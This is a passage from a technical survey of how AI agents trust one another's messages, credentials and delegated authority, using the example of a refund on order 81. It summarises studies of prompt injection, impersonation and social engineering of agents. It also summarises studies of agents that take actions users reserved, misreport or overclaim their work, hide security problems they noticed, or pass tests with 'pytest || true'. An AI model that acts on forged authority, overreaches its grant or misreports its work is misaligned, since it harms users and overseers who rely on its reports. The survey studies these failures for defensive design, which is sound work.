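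Claude's rate of acting on claims was as low as possible and Llama's was close to the maximum, so the study could have missed effects that would lower Claude's rate or raise Llama's. Llama's response to the stale credential is the most sensible result in the table, because the model could see the defect, but it still acted on nearly half of those claims. GPT-5.4 is missing because its pilot was never finished.

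Together, the two studies hint that Claude is influenced by a sender's authority but not by identity alone, which would be appropriate. The studies used different tasks, so this conclusion is tentative.

Changing the route of a message made little difference by itself. In 12,480 calls with identical final messages, none of the 27 comparisons between routes met the study's standard for a large effect. The model couldn't see the route, so this mostly confirms that it responds to the text it receives. When the relaying agents could rewrite the message, the effects were larger but inconsistent. In one setting, the same change of route lowered the rate of completed actions on false claims by 33 points for GPT-5.4 and raised it by 7 points for Llama.

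### What the model requests and what the tool pays

A model's request for a payment doesn't have to settle whether the money moves. In the guarded version of this system, the payment tool pays only if ordinary code finds a valid proof of approval. An attacker who wants money for a false claim therefore needs signers. If $\mathcal{Q}_x$ lists the groups of signers who can jointly approve action $x$, the authority cut is the size of the smallest group:

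$$\kappa_A(x) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_x} |Q|.$$

The cut is the number of signers an attacker must control to produce a valid approval for something false. It is 1 if a single signature is enough, and 2 if approval requires either any two of three signers or two particular signers. The number of agents that handle the message along the way doesn't affect the cut.

The cut is valid only if every signer has a separate key that nobody else can use, honest signers refuse to sign unsupported claims, and nobody tampers with the tool's check. If all three signers share one API key, the actual cut is 1, regardless of the policy.

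The cut limits which proofs an attacker can make, but it doesn't stop a model from asking for payment without a valid proof. In a study of 7,440 calls, Claude's requests followed the cut closely. Under a single-signer rule, it requested the action on none of the false claims when every signer was honest, and on 40% when one was compromised. When two particular signers both had to approve, one compromised signer made no difference, and two raised the rate to 33%. Nemotron requested the action on 40% to 50% of false claims even with no compromised signer, when no valid proof could exist. Claude's caution may also have kept it from acting on true claims, since it acted on only 0.8% of them under the two-of-three rule.

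Another study gave each of the four models 240 false claims with invalid proofs. GPT-5.4 requested payment in 0.8% of these cases, Claude in none, Nemotron in 52.1% and Llama in 54.2%. The payment tool had to refuse all 257 requests because its code rejects invalid proofs. This appeals to operators because the guarantee is the same for Llama as for Claude, provided that no one can make a payment except through the tool.

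After each refusal, the model received the current record, and in all 257 cases it then chose a safe step. This is encouraging about how models use facts once they have them, but a model that gave up on paying would have scored just as well, because all of these claims were false and the tool had already refused the request.

Models can detect some defects on their own. Zhu and colleagues tested ten kinds of flawed proof, and only replaying an old proof sharply reduced requests in at least three models. It reduced them by 73 points for GPT-5.4, 40 for Claude, 33 for Nemotron and 3 for Llama. A model can read an old date, but it needs to be told that a signature is mathematically wrong.

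The gate cannot stop a false claim that comes with a valid proof. In a test on 80 tasks with Llama, every false claim led to a completed action when the attacker controlled enough signers to reach the threshold, and none did when the attacker controlled fewer.

The evidence behind these figures is weaker than they suggest. Claude and Nemotron gave well-formed answers in the pilot but failed behavioural checks, so Zhu and colleagues excluded them, and they acknowledge that this may have removed the more cautious models. Llama's perfect record below the cut is also hard to reconcile with its behaviour elsewhere, since it acted on 98% of unsigned claims and requested the action on 54% of invalid proofs. An attempt to test all three structures together produced no usable evidence because the relaying agents wrote malformed messages. All the tasks were synthetic, so the rates don't measure how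 often such failures happen in working systems.

### A credential made of words

B may also hear from several verified agents at once. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) used multiple-choice questions to test how a group's labels affect a model. They tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again with the answers of seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong option. These participants were scripted, so the researchers could change the labels and keep everything else the same.

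Without labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. When the prompt described the seven as safety-aligned or safety-audited, the rate rose to 23.5%.

The higher figure seems to come from runs where the prompt gave the model the same credential as its peers. When the prompt left out the model's own status, the rate was 19.6%, so roughly 6 of the 10 extra points came from the peers' credential and 4 from sharing it. Sharing a meaningless label also raised the rate, by 3 points when the prompt put the model and its peers in "Group Blue". A wrong majority from "Group Green" lowered it by 9 points. If every agent in a network holds a credential, including B, the credential and the shared status would push B in the same direction.

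Most worryingly, the models chose the wrong answer more often when one of the seven participants gave the right answer but lacked the credential. They did so 35.8% of the time, 12 percentage points more than when nobody dissented. If several verified agents tell B that Alice approved the refund, an unverified agent that correctly objects could make B more likely to pay.

Because the majority was always wrong, the experiment can't show whether credentials would help models as much when the majority was right. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) tested both cases and found that authority labels made models more likely to choose the endorsed answer whether it was right or wrong. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), a group's credibility label influenced models more than its size did. The paper suggests that models may have learned to treat the word "expert" as strong evidence in itself.

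Soffer and colleagues used models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and 3, and Qwen 2.5 families, which are old or small by the standards of late 2026. In the credential tests, the models had to answer without reasoning first. In the tests without credentials, reasoning halved the unlabelled rate to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of group labels. Reasoning may well shrink the effect of credentials too, but nobody repeated the credential tests with it. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money should probably expect the larger effects.

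The credential in this experiment was a sentence in the prompt that no one checked, and Soffer and colleagues warn that any peer could gain influence by claiming one. The result is still relevant to verified senders, because if code verifies a real certificate and then writes "safety-audited" into the prompt, the model reads the same words.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why the model can't do the checking itself. The paper compares a tool's output with text that a user made to look like it, but the argument applies equally to agents. Let $Q_1$ be the probability distribution of what the model reads when a message has a genuine origin, and $Q_0$ the distribution when somebody has forged it. If both kinds are equally common, even the best possible judge goes wrong with probability

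$$P_{\mathrm{err}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(Q_0,Q_1)\big).$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. A forger who can write the label can produce exactly the text a genuine sender would, so the distance is 0 and the judge can do no better than chance. A cryptographic check outside the text brings the distance close to 1, because a forger almost never passes it.

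B's operator should therefore have ordinary code write the label in a place where no sender can write. This protects the label from forgery, but B can still give too much weight to a genuine one. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), the test system authenticated every peer, and violations were still common. The study included no forged identities for comparison, so it can't show whether authentication made violations more or less common.

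### Rank, names and plausible requests

A label is only one of the cues a model can use to judge who is speaking. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSAFETY*, built 120 attacks on personal assistants that can read files, send email and run code. Attacks hidden in files of working instructions succeeded 69% of the time on average, compared with 61% for emails from trusted senders and 38% for web pages. This order is consistent with assistants being less cautious toward sources they trust, although the attacks differed in content as well as channel.

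Rank mattered less than whether the request suited the sender. In one case, a message in the treasurer's name got an assistant to leak confidential data, while one in the chief financial officer's name failed. Wei and colleagues conclude that the best person to impersonate is a colleague who might plausibly make that request. One case doesn't establish a rate, but if the pattern holds more widely, attackers have little reason to target the most senior agent in a company and would instead target A, whose ordinary job is to ask for refunds.

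Claude Sonnet 4.6 also leaked more when the sender's name was familiar. It faced eight attacks, each designed to extract five planted secrets. It leaked all 40 secrets when the workspace identified colleagues by name, so that the attacker's email matched a known colleague, and 19 when job titles replaced the names. Wei and colleagues describe identity verification as a primary mechanism in how the agent decides whom to trust, but the agent only matched a name in an email to a name in its files, which is weaker than verification.

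The form of the message also mattered. Wei and colleagues showed the same model three web pages with matching style and different wording. When one page contained an instruction to update a database, the model checked four other sources and refused. When another contained a false statement that a value didn't match the live system, the model accepted it and put it in a report to a vice-president. Three pages are weak evidence, but A's message to B, "Alice approved refunds up to $200 for this order", takes the riskier form because it reports a fact rather than giving an instruction.

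It's less clear whether models trust one another more than they trust people. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had models play a game in which one player sends money to another and hopes to get some back. Most models sent more to humans than to agents, and telling them to distrust the other player worked more reliably than telling them to trust. But in Soffer and colleagues' experiments, a wrong majority swayed the models 17.4% of the time when its members were AI assistants and 11.8% when they were human. These results may not conflict, because sending money and changing an answer are different kinds of trust, and the studies used different models.

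### How "unverified" drops out of a message

Agent A might write to agent B, "According to the notes field, Alice approved this, but I haven't verified it." If B then tells the accounting agent "Alice approved this", the claim seems more reliable even though there is no new evidence for it. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, call this kind of failure semantic laundering.

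They define the support (or warrant) for a statement $P$ as a pair,

$$\mathrm{warrant}(P) = \langle O, I\rangle,$$

where $O$ is the set of observations behind it and $I$ the rules of inference that lead from them to $P$. A step adds support only if it brings in a new observation or a new rule that somebody has independently validated. Laundering occurs when a weakly supported statement passes through a trusted interface and comes out with strong support, although no step in between added any.

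In Romanchuk and Bondar's main example, an agent asks a "risk expert" tool about a task. The tool passes the question to a second language model, and the reply "High risk" comes back marked as a tool result. The result of a database query gets the same mark, so the agent treats the second model's guess as an observation. They argue that circular justification is inevitable if a system accepts every tool result as an observation and lets model-written statements help decide which other statements count as established. A better model wouldn't fix this, because it would still produce statements rather than observe anything. They propose dividing tools into observers (such as database queries and sensors), computations (such as sorting a list) and generators (such as language models). A generator's output would never count as an observation.

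The argument is conceptual, with no measurements, and seems too strict about generators. By this definition, a second model's opinion adds no support, no matter how accurate that model has been. But if a reviewing model reliably catches false approvals and seldom flags genuine ones, its warning gives B a good reason to hold a payment.

The scheme is too lenient for order 81. It counts a database query as an observer, so the notes field would get the strongest label even though a customer wrote it. The query shows only that the field contains a sentence about Alice. To catch this, the scheme would have to label individual fields or claims, not just tools.

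Memory creates the same problem. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) opens with an imagined case in which an agent guesses that a customer is on the enterprise plan and saves the guess without checking it. Four days later, an agent in a new session queries the memory store about the customer, and the store returns the note with a record number and a timestamp, so the guess now looks like the result of a lookup.

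Romanchuk and Bondar do not settle how support carries over from one agent to the next, but a signed message is an obvious candidate for a trusted interface. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) found that ordinary summaries and memory notes often omit the warning that an authorization is unverified, and that models that heed the warning approve many more risky actions when it is missing.

A signature can't restore the warning, because B signs the sentence it wrote, which no longer includes the word "unverified". If each summary kept the warning 90% of the time (an invented figure), about a third of unverified claims would have lost it after four summaries.

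## Limiting what a verified agent may ask for

B can also use A's identity without believing anything A writes. Once the signature shows that a request comes from A, ordinary code can look up what A may request and refuse everything else. If A has no right to request refunds on order 81, the code refuses the request regardless of A's reputation or explanation. A can also attach an approval that Alice signed herself, so that B doesn't have to rely on a summary that may have dropped the word "unverified" along the way.

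### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The staff gave a compiler, a program that translates code, permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record statistics about its own use. The same directory held the company's billing records. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

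No identity check would have helped, since both the compiler and its permission were genuine. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Attempts to patch the rules made them more complicated. Hardy's last written version of the conditions for opening a file needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

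Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference to a file that also carries permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A user who can't write to the billing file has no capability for writing to it, so the compiler can't overwrite the file on that user's behalf.

B is in the compiler's position if it can pay refunds on any order and A can't pay any. When A sends an order number and an amount, B pays with its own permission, so both A and the customer whose note steered A have in effect used B's authority. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a proposal for controlling delegated work, describes the same problem in agents that hold a user's authority.

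### Which tools, and which calls

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, checked whether popular software for building agents guards against this by auditing the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent has, which the paper calls capability gating. (This differs from Hardy's capabilities, each of which covers a particular object.) None of the audited software, by default, checks the values in each call against a policy before the tool runs.

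LangChain, for example, looks up the tool the model named, checks that the inputs have the right form, and runs it. That check accepts any number as a refund amount, and it would accept an attacker's account number, which has the same form as a merchant's. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and relies on the limits of the company's API key, but it passes on the amount and the customer as the model wrote them. Developers can add their own checks. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim that any of these products has a security flaw in the usual sense, and didn't audit Stripe's own servers.

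The paper's remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary code between the model and its tools. It refuses a call unless the policy lists the tool, restricted values such as the receiving account are on an approved list, and the amount is between zero and a ceiling. Where the policy requires it, the call also needs a key that stops the same request from running twice. In a demonstration with a pretend merchant, LangChain's defaults let through a call that switched the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and ScopeGate refused the identical call. It also refused 48 hand-written bypass attempts and 29 more from a GLM-5.2 attacker that was given the reason for each refusal. An earlier prototype accepted "not a number" as an amount, because that special value never counts as greater than the ceiling.

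These are small tests run by the person who built the gate. ScopeGate refused none of the ten legitimate requests in the main benign test, but the main drawback of such a gate is that it may refuse unusual but proper refunds, and ten requests can't include many of those. The published algorithm also keeps no running total, so ten separate refunds of $120 on order 81 would each pass a ceiling of $200.

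### From Alice to the payment tool

Unlike a standing policy, which covers what A may do in general, Alice's approval applies to one order for a limited time. Suppose that at 2:00 p.m. she approves refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour. A system that passes this authority along the chain could work as follows.

1. Alice confirms the order, the limit and the time on a screen that no language model controls. An approval service signs a grant containing those terms and A's public key.
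2. A decides that the refund should be $120. It signs a narrower grant for B, which covers order 81, allows up to $120, expires at 2:15 and contains B's public key.
3. B sends the payment tool both grants, along with its own signed request for $120.
4. The payment tool checks that the approval service signed A's grant, that A signed B's grant, and that B signed the request. It also checks the expiry times, and that each document permits no more than the one before.

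Write $G_0$ for Alice's grant and $G_1, G_2, \dots$ for the grants that agents derive from it. The rule for passing authority on is

$$G_{i+1} \sqsubseteq G_i,$$

which means that $G_i$ already permits everything that $G_{i+1}$ permits. If the customer's note hijacks A, A can ask for $2,000, or for a refund on order 82, and can invent a moving story to go with it. The payment tool refuses without reading the story.

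Narrowing each grant doesn't limit total spending, though. A could give B and C a $200 grant each. Both are within Alice's grant, but together they would permit $400. The payment tool therefore has to record how much of Alice's original $200 is left. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for checking the authority of people and agents, reserves the amount against both single-payment and total limits before it issues a single-use credential. The reservation has to come first because B and C may request payment at the same moment.

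The narrowing itself doesn't require a call back to the issuer. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, introduced a credential that any holder can restrict before passing it on. It relies on an HMAC, a hash that depends on a secret key. The payment service picks a secret $K$ and an identifier $id$, and attaches conditions $c_1, c_2, \dots$ such as "order 81 only" and "at most $200":

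$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, id), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i).$$

A receives the identifier, the conditions and only the last value, $s_k$. To add "at most $120", A uses $s_k$ as the key for one more step and sends B the longer list with the new value. B can't remove the condition, because it would need $s_k$ and can't compute it from the new value. If B adds "at most $500", the $120 limit still applies, because the payment service recomputes the chain from $K$ and enforces every condition on the list.

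A macaroon is a bearer token, as Hacking Distributed (2014) explains, so a thief can use it unless a further condition requires proof that the sender holds B's private key. Narrowing the macaroon restricts B but not A, which keeps its own broader copy. Only a party that knows $K$ can check the chain. This is fine when the payment service issues and verifies its own credentials but awkward between companies, where ordinary public-key signatures, as in the four steps above, work better.

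### Who writes the limits

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) build grants like Alice's from the login systems that websites already use. Their design has three signed tokens. An ID token identifies the person, and an agent-ID token describes the agent. The person signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states the limits and expiry. Any service that trusts the login provider can then verify that this person authorized this agent.

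South and colleagues want limits on resources, such as files and accounts, written in a structured form that ordinary code enforces. They consider plain-language instructions too ambiguous to be the only control. Structured limits also hold even if someone tricks the model. They suit some jobs poorly, though, because a rule for "settle this complaint fairly" is much harder to write than a list of folders an agent may open.

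Most people won't write structured rules, so South and colleagues have a language model draft them from the user's own sentence, and the user reviews the draft. Mellafe Zuvic would forbid this, allowing no part of the policy to come from a model's output, even indirectly, because the injection that corrupts a request could corrupt the limits too. For refunds, the stricter position seems right, since a form with fields for the order, the amount and the time is enough. For an instruction such as "work on this project but stay out of the financial folders", somebody has to find and list the folders, and a model's draft may be the only practical way to do it. Alice then has to read what she approves, and South and colleagues warn that people who see too many requests for approval start granting them without reading them properly. If the draft wrongly allows $2,000 and Alice approves it, every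 later check will enforce that limit.

### Signed mandates for purchases

The most developed public design of this kind is Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which governs purchases by agents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two signed documents. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these items, and a Payment Mandate shows the holder of the user's card details that the agent may pay for them. (Accounts of version 0.1 describe Intent and Cart Mandates instead, according to the documentation of FARIGATE, a product that checks AP2 mandates.)

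If the user is present, they see the final checkout and sign it. If not, the user signs "open" mandates in advance, which contain the agent's public key and constraints on the purchase. The specification recommends that these mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The agent drafts them, but the screen where the user approves them must run without a language model.

When the agent later finds an item, the merchant signs a description of the checkout. The agent then signs "closed" mandates for this exact purchase, tied to the merchant's description by a hash. The merchant checks the signatures, the hash and the user's constraints before completing the sale, and the card provider makes similar checks before releasing a means of payment. Both must use ordinary code for these checks, even if a language model handles the rest of their work. AP2's designers assume that the agent itself may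 be the attacker, so the merchant doesn't have to trust the agent's account of what the user wanted.

One rule fits poorly with that assumption because it relies on the suspect agent to comply. To keep an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases, the specification forbids the agent to present the mandate again unless the earlier attempt was rejected. *Provable Authority* reports that Lan and colleagues have proposed an addition to AP2 that enforces single use.

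An approved agent provider may also sign an open mandate in place of the user. A merchant that accepts this signature is trusting the provider to have obtained the user's consent. AP2 wouldn't settle the refund on order 81, because it covers purchases and its current specification doesn't cover passing mandates from one agent to another.

### Whether limits survive delegation

Without signed grants, agents usually pass limits along in prose. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works when nobody is attacking. They wrote 600 office tasks, each combining work the agents should do with actions the user has reserved. In one, the agents must check and prepare a batch of supplier payments but issue none until the user approves, although the tool that issues payments is available throughout.

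Xu and colleagues ran the tasks with a single agent, with networks of two to eight peers, and with trees in which supervisors divide the work and only the agents at the bottom use tools. The table gives averages over five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Plus, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Arrangement | Tasks with all required work done | Tasks with a reserved action taken |
|---|---|---|
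| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peer networks | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

The number of agents doesn't explain the difference, because the largest peer network and the deepest tree both had eight agents using tools. Xu and colleagues attribute it to restatement. A peer that receives the user's request can act on the original wording, but an agent at the bottom of a tree sees only what its supervisor wrote. More than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff, however deep the tree was. Deeper trees mostly gave the agents more opportunities to act without a restriction that had already been lost.

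The choice of models mattered in a way that testing them separately would have missed. Teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol lost or weakened the restriction in 44.7% of runs but almost never took the reserved action, apparently because the agents at the bottom held back anyway. When Sol supervised the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the mixed trees took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks. Trees of Sol alone did so in 1.0%, and trees of Nano alone in about 9%. Companies have a financial reason to build exactly this mixture. (All of Sol's published rates are multiples of half a percent, which suggests that its runs covered 200 tasks instead of 600, so its low rates rest on very few events.)

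Xu and colleagues then added a gate that allows a call, refuses it or asks for confirmation, and compared two places to keep the policy. In the Source version, a separate model reads the user's original request, writes a rule for each tool, and stores the rules where the working agents can't change them. In the Chain version, each agent passes the policy to the next and may only narrow it, as in the grants from Alice to B.

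Chain stopped every reserved action, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks required and lowered completion by as much as 36.3 percentage points. The supervisors couldn't foresee what the agents below them would need, so they narrowed permissions too much. Source allowed some reserved actions but reduced them for every model. It blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and changed completion by no more than 4.5 percentage points. The main runs automatically approved every request for confirmation, so a careful user might have stopped some of the remaining reserved actions.

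The result points to a weakness in macaroons and similar schemes, though not in their cryptography. The rule $G_{i+1} \sqsubseteq G_i$ prevents an agent from passing on too much authority, but an agent that passes on none also satisfies it. If A's model decides that B only needs to look up order 81, B receives a valid grant that doesn't let it pay. A probable fix is to have ordinary code choose the narrower terms, or to pass Alice's grant along unchanged and have the payment tool check each request against it. The experiment also had no attacker. The risk of a hijacked supervisor is a good reason to prefer limits that can only shrink, but nobody has measured how the two versions compare in that case.

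### What developers tell models about other agents

If no gate exists, or the gate allows the call, how a model treats a message from another agent depends on its training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company intends its Claude models to behave, makes the weight of a message depend on the sender's role. Claude should give weight to the instructions of its principals, meaning Anthropic, the operator who built the application, and the user. When one copy of Claude directs others, it acts as their operator or user, so they should normally follow its instructions. It should treat whatever they send back as information, without authority over it. Claude should be courteous to an agent outside this hierarchy, such as the other side's agent in a negotiation, but doesn't have to follow its instructions.

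OpenAI also ranks the sources of instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for settling conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The first version of the spec, from 2024, ranked tools below users and required models to treat instructions inside tool outputs and quoted text as information, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a post published at the time on the blog thezvi. Under that rule, a model would treat instructions in another agent's reply as information rather than orders if the reply arrived as a tool result. Anthropic treats subagents' replies the same way.

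Neither ranking is based on credentials. A certificate can prove that A is the refund agent, but it doesn't make A one of B's principals. If A and B belong to different companies, Anthropic's rules don't require B to follow A's instructions. If A is B's supervisor, B should treat a reasonable request from A much as it would one from an employer or a user, so a hijacked A has real influence over B. The same rule gives a subagent in one of Xu and colleagues' trees little reason to doubt a task when its supervisor has left out the user's restriction.

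Both companies present these documents as aims. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that its production models don't yet fully reflect the text, and Anthropic says something similar about Claude. The rule about information is also limited. It turns "pay $120 on order 81" from a command into information, but "Alice approved refunds up to $200" was already information, and B still has to decide whether to believe it.

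### Harm within the grant

With signed grants, B doesn't have to believe that sentence, because it can check Alice's approval directly. A hijacked A can still do anything its grants allow. If $\ell_g$ is the limit of grant $g$ and $u_g$ is the amount already spent, the most an attacker can take at a given moment is

$$L = \sum_{g} (\ell_g - u_g),$$

summed over every grant that A currently holds. With 50 untouched grants of $200, that is $10,000. This is far less than an agent without limits could pay out in an hour, but new grants keep arriving until somebody notices that A has gone wrong.

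A grant can also limit where the money goes, for instance to the card that paid for the order. This stops a thief from sending the refund elsewhere, but it doesn't stop the customer who planted the note on order 81, because the refund would go to that customer's own card.

Alice's signature doesn't show that she had good reason to approve, either. She may have approved up to $200 because A told her that the goods arrived broken, and A may have taken this from the notes field. Her grant would be valid, A's request would be within it, and the payment tool would correctly issue the refund even if the goods had arrived intact. The grant also replaces only one of the three claims in A's original message. B still has only A's word for the other two, that the refund tests passed and that A fetched the order from a given host.

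## Messages that carry evidence for their claims

Signed records could also replace A's word for the other two claims. B could then accept the claims without having to judge whether A is trustworthy, as long as the records came from someone in a position to know.

B can't get the same result by reading A's messages more carefully. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) discuss an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden instruction, and paying is the right response if the statement is true. To test whether software can detect such claims, they wrote pairs of office emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, that clause claimed an authorization the user had never given. Two prompt-injection detectors had AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59 at distinguishing the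 versions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no fixed rule can solve the problem. An attacker can always make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true, and a defender who rejects all such claims also rejects the true ones. But their argument assumes that the agent has no evidence when it decides, and a record of the approval would provide some.

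### The refund with records attached

Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), the October 2026 proposal that the refund example comes from, adapts proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s. In proof-carrying code, a software supplier attaches a proof that the program is safe, and the customer's computer checks the proof instead of trusting the supplier. In PCM, the "proof" is a set of signed records of events. For order 81, the process would work as follows.

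1. A asks for authority to refund up to $200 on order 81 for one hour. The signer, a separate program that A can't control, records the request, asks Alice, and records her answer.
2. A runs the refund tests and fetches the order through an executor, another separate service. The executor reports each result directly to the signer.
3. A writes its message to B and picks the records that support each claim. The signer supplies them, with proof that they belong to its log.
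4. The signer signs the message for A, which never holds a key. It makes sure that A isn't posing as another agent, but it doesn't check the claims.
5. B checks the signature and the records against the signer's public key, without contacting A or the signer, and marks each claim proven, unproven or failed.

The log is a Merkle tree, a structure that lets B confirm that a record belongs to the log without seeing the rest of it. The signer hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value $R$ remains, and signs $R$. In Ghosh's worked example, the log has nine records, numbered 0 to 8, and Alice's approval takes up records 3, 4 and 5. Write $h_3$ for the hash of record 3, and $h_{0\text{–}1}$ for the combined hash of records 0 and 1. Leaving out some prefix bytes,

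$$R = H\Big(H\big(H(h_{0\text{–}1} \,\|\, H(h_2 \,\|\, h_3)) \,\|\, h_{4\text{–}7}\big) \,\|\, h_8\Big).$$

B computes $h_3$ from the record and receives the other four hashes from A. If combining them gives the signed $R$, the record is genuine and unaltered. A proof for a log of $n$ records needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ hashes, or 20 for a million records. B learns nothing about other customers' orders.

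B has to check that a record is genuine and that it supports the claim. The second check is harder, and an agent can exploit any looseness in it. Agents choose the names of their own tool calls, so A could name a harmless file-reading call "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and cite her approval as evidence for the refund. PCM therefore requires three linked records, which show what A asked to do, what the signer asked Alice, and what she answered. B can also require that the approval cover this exact request.

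A claim about tests must name one plain command. The command `pytest || true` runs a common testing program but reports success even if every test fails, so PCM marks any claim based on it as failed.

| What A claims and attaches | Result |
|---|---|
| Alice approved, with all three records | Proven |
| Alice approved, with one digit of a record's hash changed | Failed |
| Alice approved this $120 refund, with records of her approving $5 | Failed |
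| The tests passed, with no evidence | Unproven |
| The tests passed, with A's own report of the result | Unproven |
| The tests passed, with the executor's record of the result | Proven |

If A believed the customer's note, it will claim an approval that no record supports. The claim is unproven if A attaches no evidence, and it fails if A attaches the order. If B's rules require a grant for every refund, B rejects the whole request.

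Ghosh recommends that ordinary code verify each message before it reaches B's model. The code would drop rejected messages and label each claim in the rest as "proven" or as something the sender says. Labels alone may not be enough, since the agents that Louck and colleagues tested often ignored a similar warning. For payments, a safer design would have the code refuse any request whose required claims are unproven.

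### Why an agent's own report never counts

An agent can also run a tool itself and report the result to the signer. The signer logs the report but marks it as the agent's own. PCM never treats a claim as proven from such a report alone, because a tamper-proof log doesn't show that what the agent reported is true. A can't pass its report off as the executor's by writing "executor" in it, because B reads the source from a field that only the signer fills in.

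The rule also matters for honest agents, because their reports are often wrong too. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents sets of files to review. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of those incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

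Other work finds the same problem at rates that vary widely by task. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) reports that agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed runs in some customer-service tasks, but in only 3% in a telecom setting where the user could also take actions. Among coding agents that explicitly stated whether they had finished, the figure was 75.8%.

Having a second model read the report doesn't help much. The best judge model Advani tried scored 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, apparently because the judges responded to confident closing language. A simple detector based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on the same tasks, so the reports do contain clues, but B's model is likely to miss them.

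Agents also leave security problems they have noticed out of their reports. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), a planted file had the same name as a module that the agent's code expected to load. Agents ran the planted code in 62 trials and showed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of them. Only 13 final reports mentioned the problem, and some of those denied that the code had run, though independent logs showed that it had. In one trial, the agent had deleted the file that the planted code left behind, so an inspection of the folder afterward would have found nothing.

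An executor's record would have corrected these reports, but it can't make up for weak tests. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies relays, services that many users place between an agent and its model to save money or get around regional restrictions. A relay can read and change the model's replies. In the attack, the model writes a correct bug fix, the relay inserts a vulnerability, and the agent applies the altered fix and runs the tests. On real bugs in the web framework Django, the altered code passed the public tests but failed a hidden security check in 69% of cases.

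The agent's statement that the tests passed is true in these cases, and PCM would mark it proven. Luo and colleagues propose that the model's provider sign the parts of each reply that the agent will execute. The agent's machine would check that signature before acting, and in their tests this check caught every altered reply. The provider's signature shows that the fix came from the model, while the executor's record shows that the tests ran.

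### A benchmark of 712 lies

Ghosh built a benchmark, PCM-Lies, to measure how many false claims a receiver would accept. Its 926 messages came from real test runs, web requests, file writes and approvals on one computer. Of these, 712 contained lies of 16 classes. The others were true, and 96 of them had their evidence removed or replaced with the agent's own report. The program that generated each message labelled it according to what had happened, so the labels did not depend on PCM's verdicts.

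The table shows how many lies each kind of receiver accepted. "Log receipts" prove that a record is in a trusted log, as in the SCITT standard for software supply chains, but don't include PCM's rules about what a record proves.

| Kind of lie | Number | A2A, with or without signed Agent Cards | Signed HTTP messages with replay checks | Log receipts | AP2 mandates | PCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
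| False claim about an event | 192 | 192 | 192 | 182 | 146 | 0 |
| Forged or borrowed evidence | 265 | 265 | 265 | 113 | 208 | 0 |
| Authority the sender lacks | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 21 | 0 |
| Replayed or misdirected message | 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 36 | 0 |
| Deceptive spelling or other message-level trick | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 83 | 0 |
| Evidence that is out of date | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
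| Total | 712 | 712 | 682 | 550 | 504 | 10 |

Signing the Agent Card caught no lies, because the signature doesn't cover messages. Signing HTTP messages caught 30 of the 50 replays and misdirected messages. It missed 10 replays that arrived after the receiver had restarted and lost its record of earlier messages. It also missed every false claim about an event, because an agent can sign a false claim with its own key.

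Log receipts caught 162 lies, mostly forged or altered evidence. But a receiver that checks only whether a record is in the log will accept a genuine record of a failed test run as evidence that the tests passed. AP2's signed mandates, which show what a user has authorized, caught most of the lies about authority and approvals but none of the 450 lies about tests, hosts and files, because AP2 doesn't cover those subjects.

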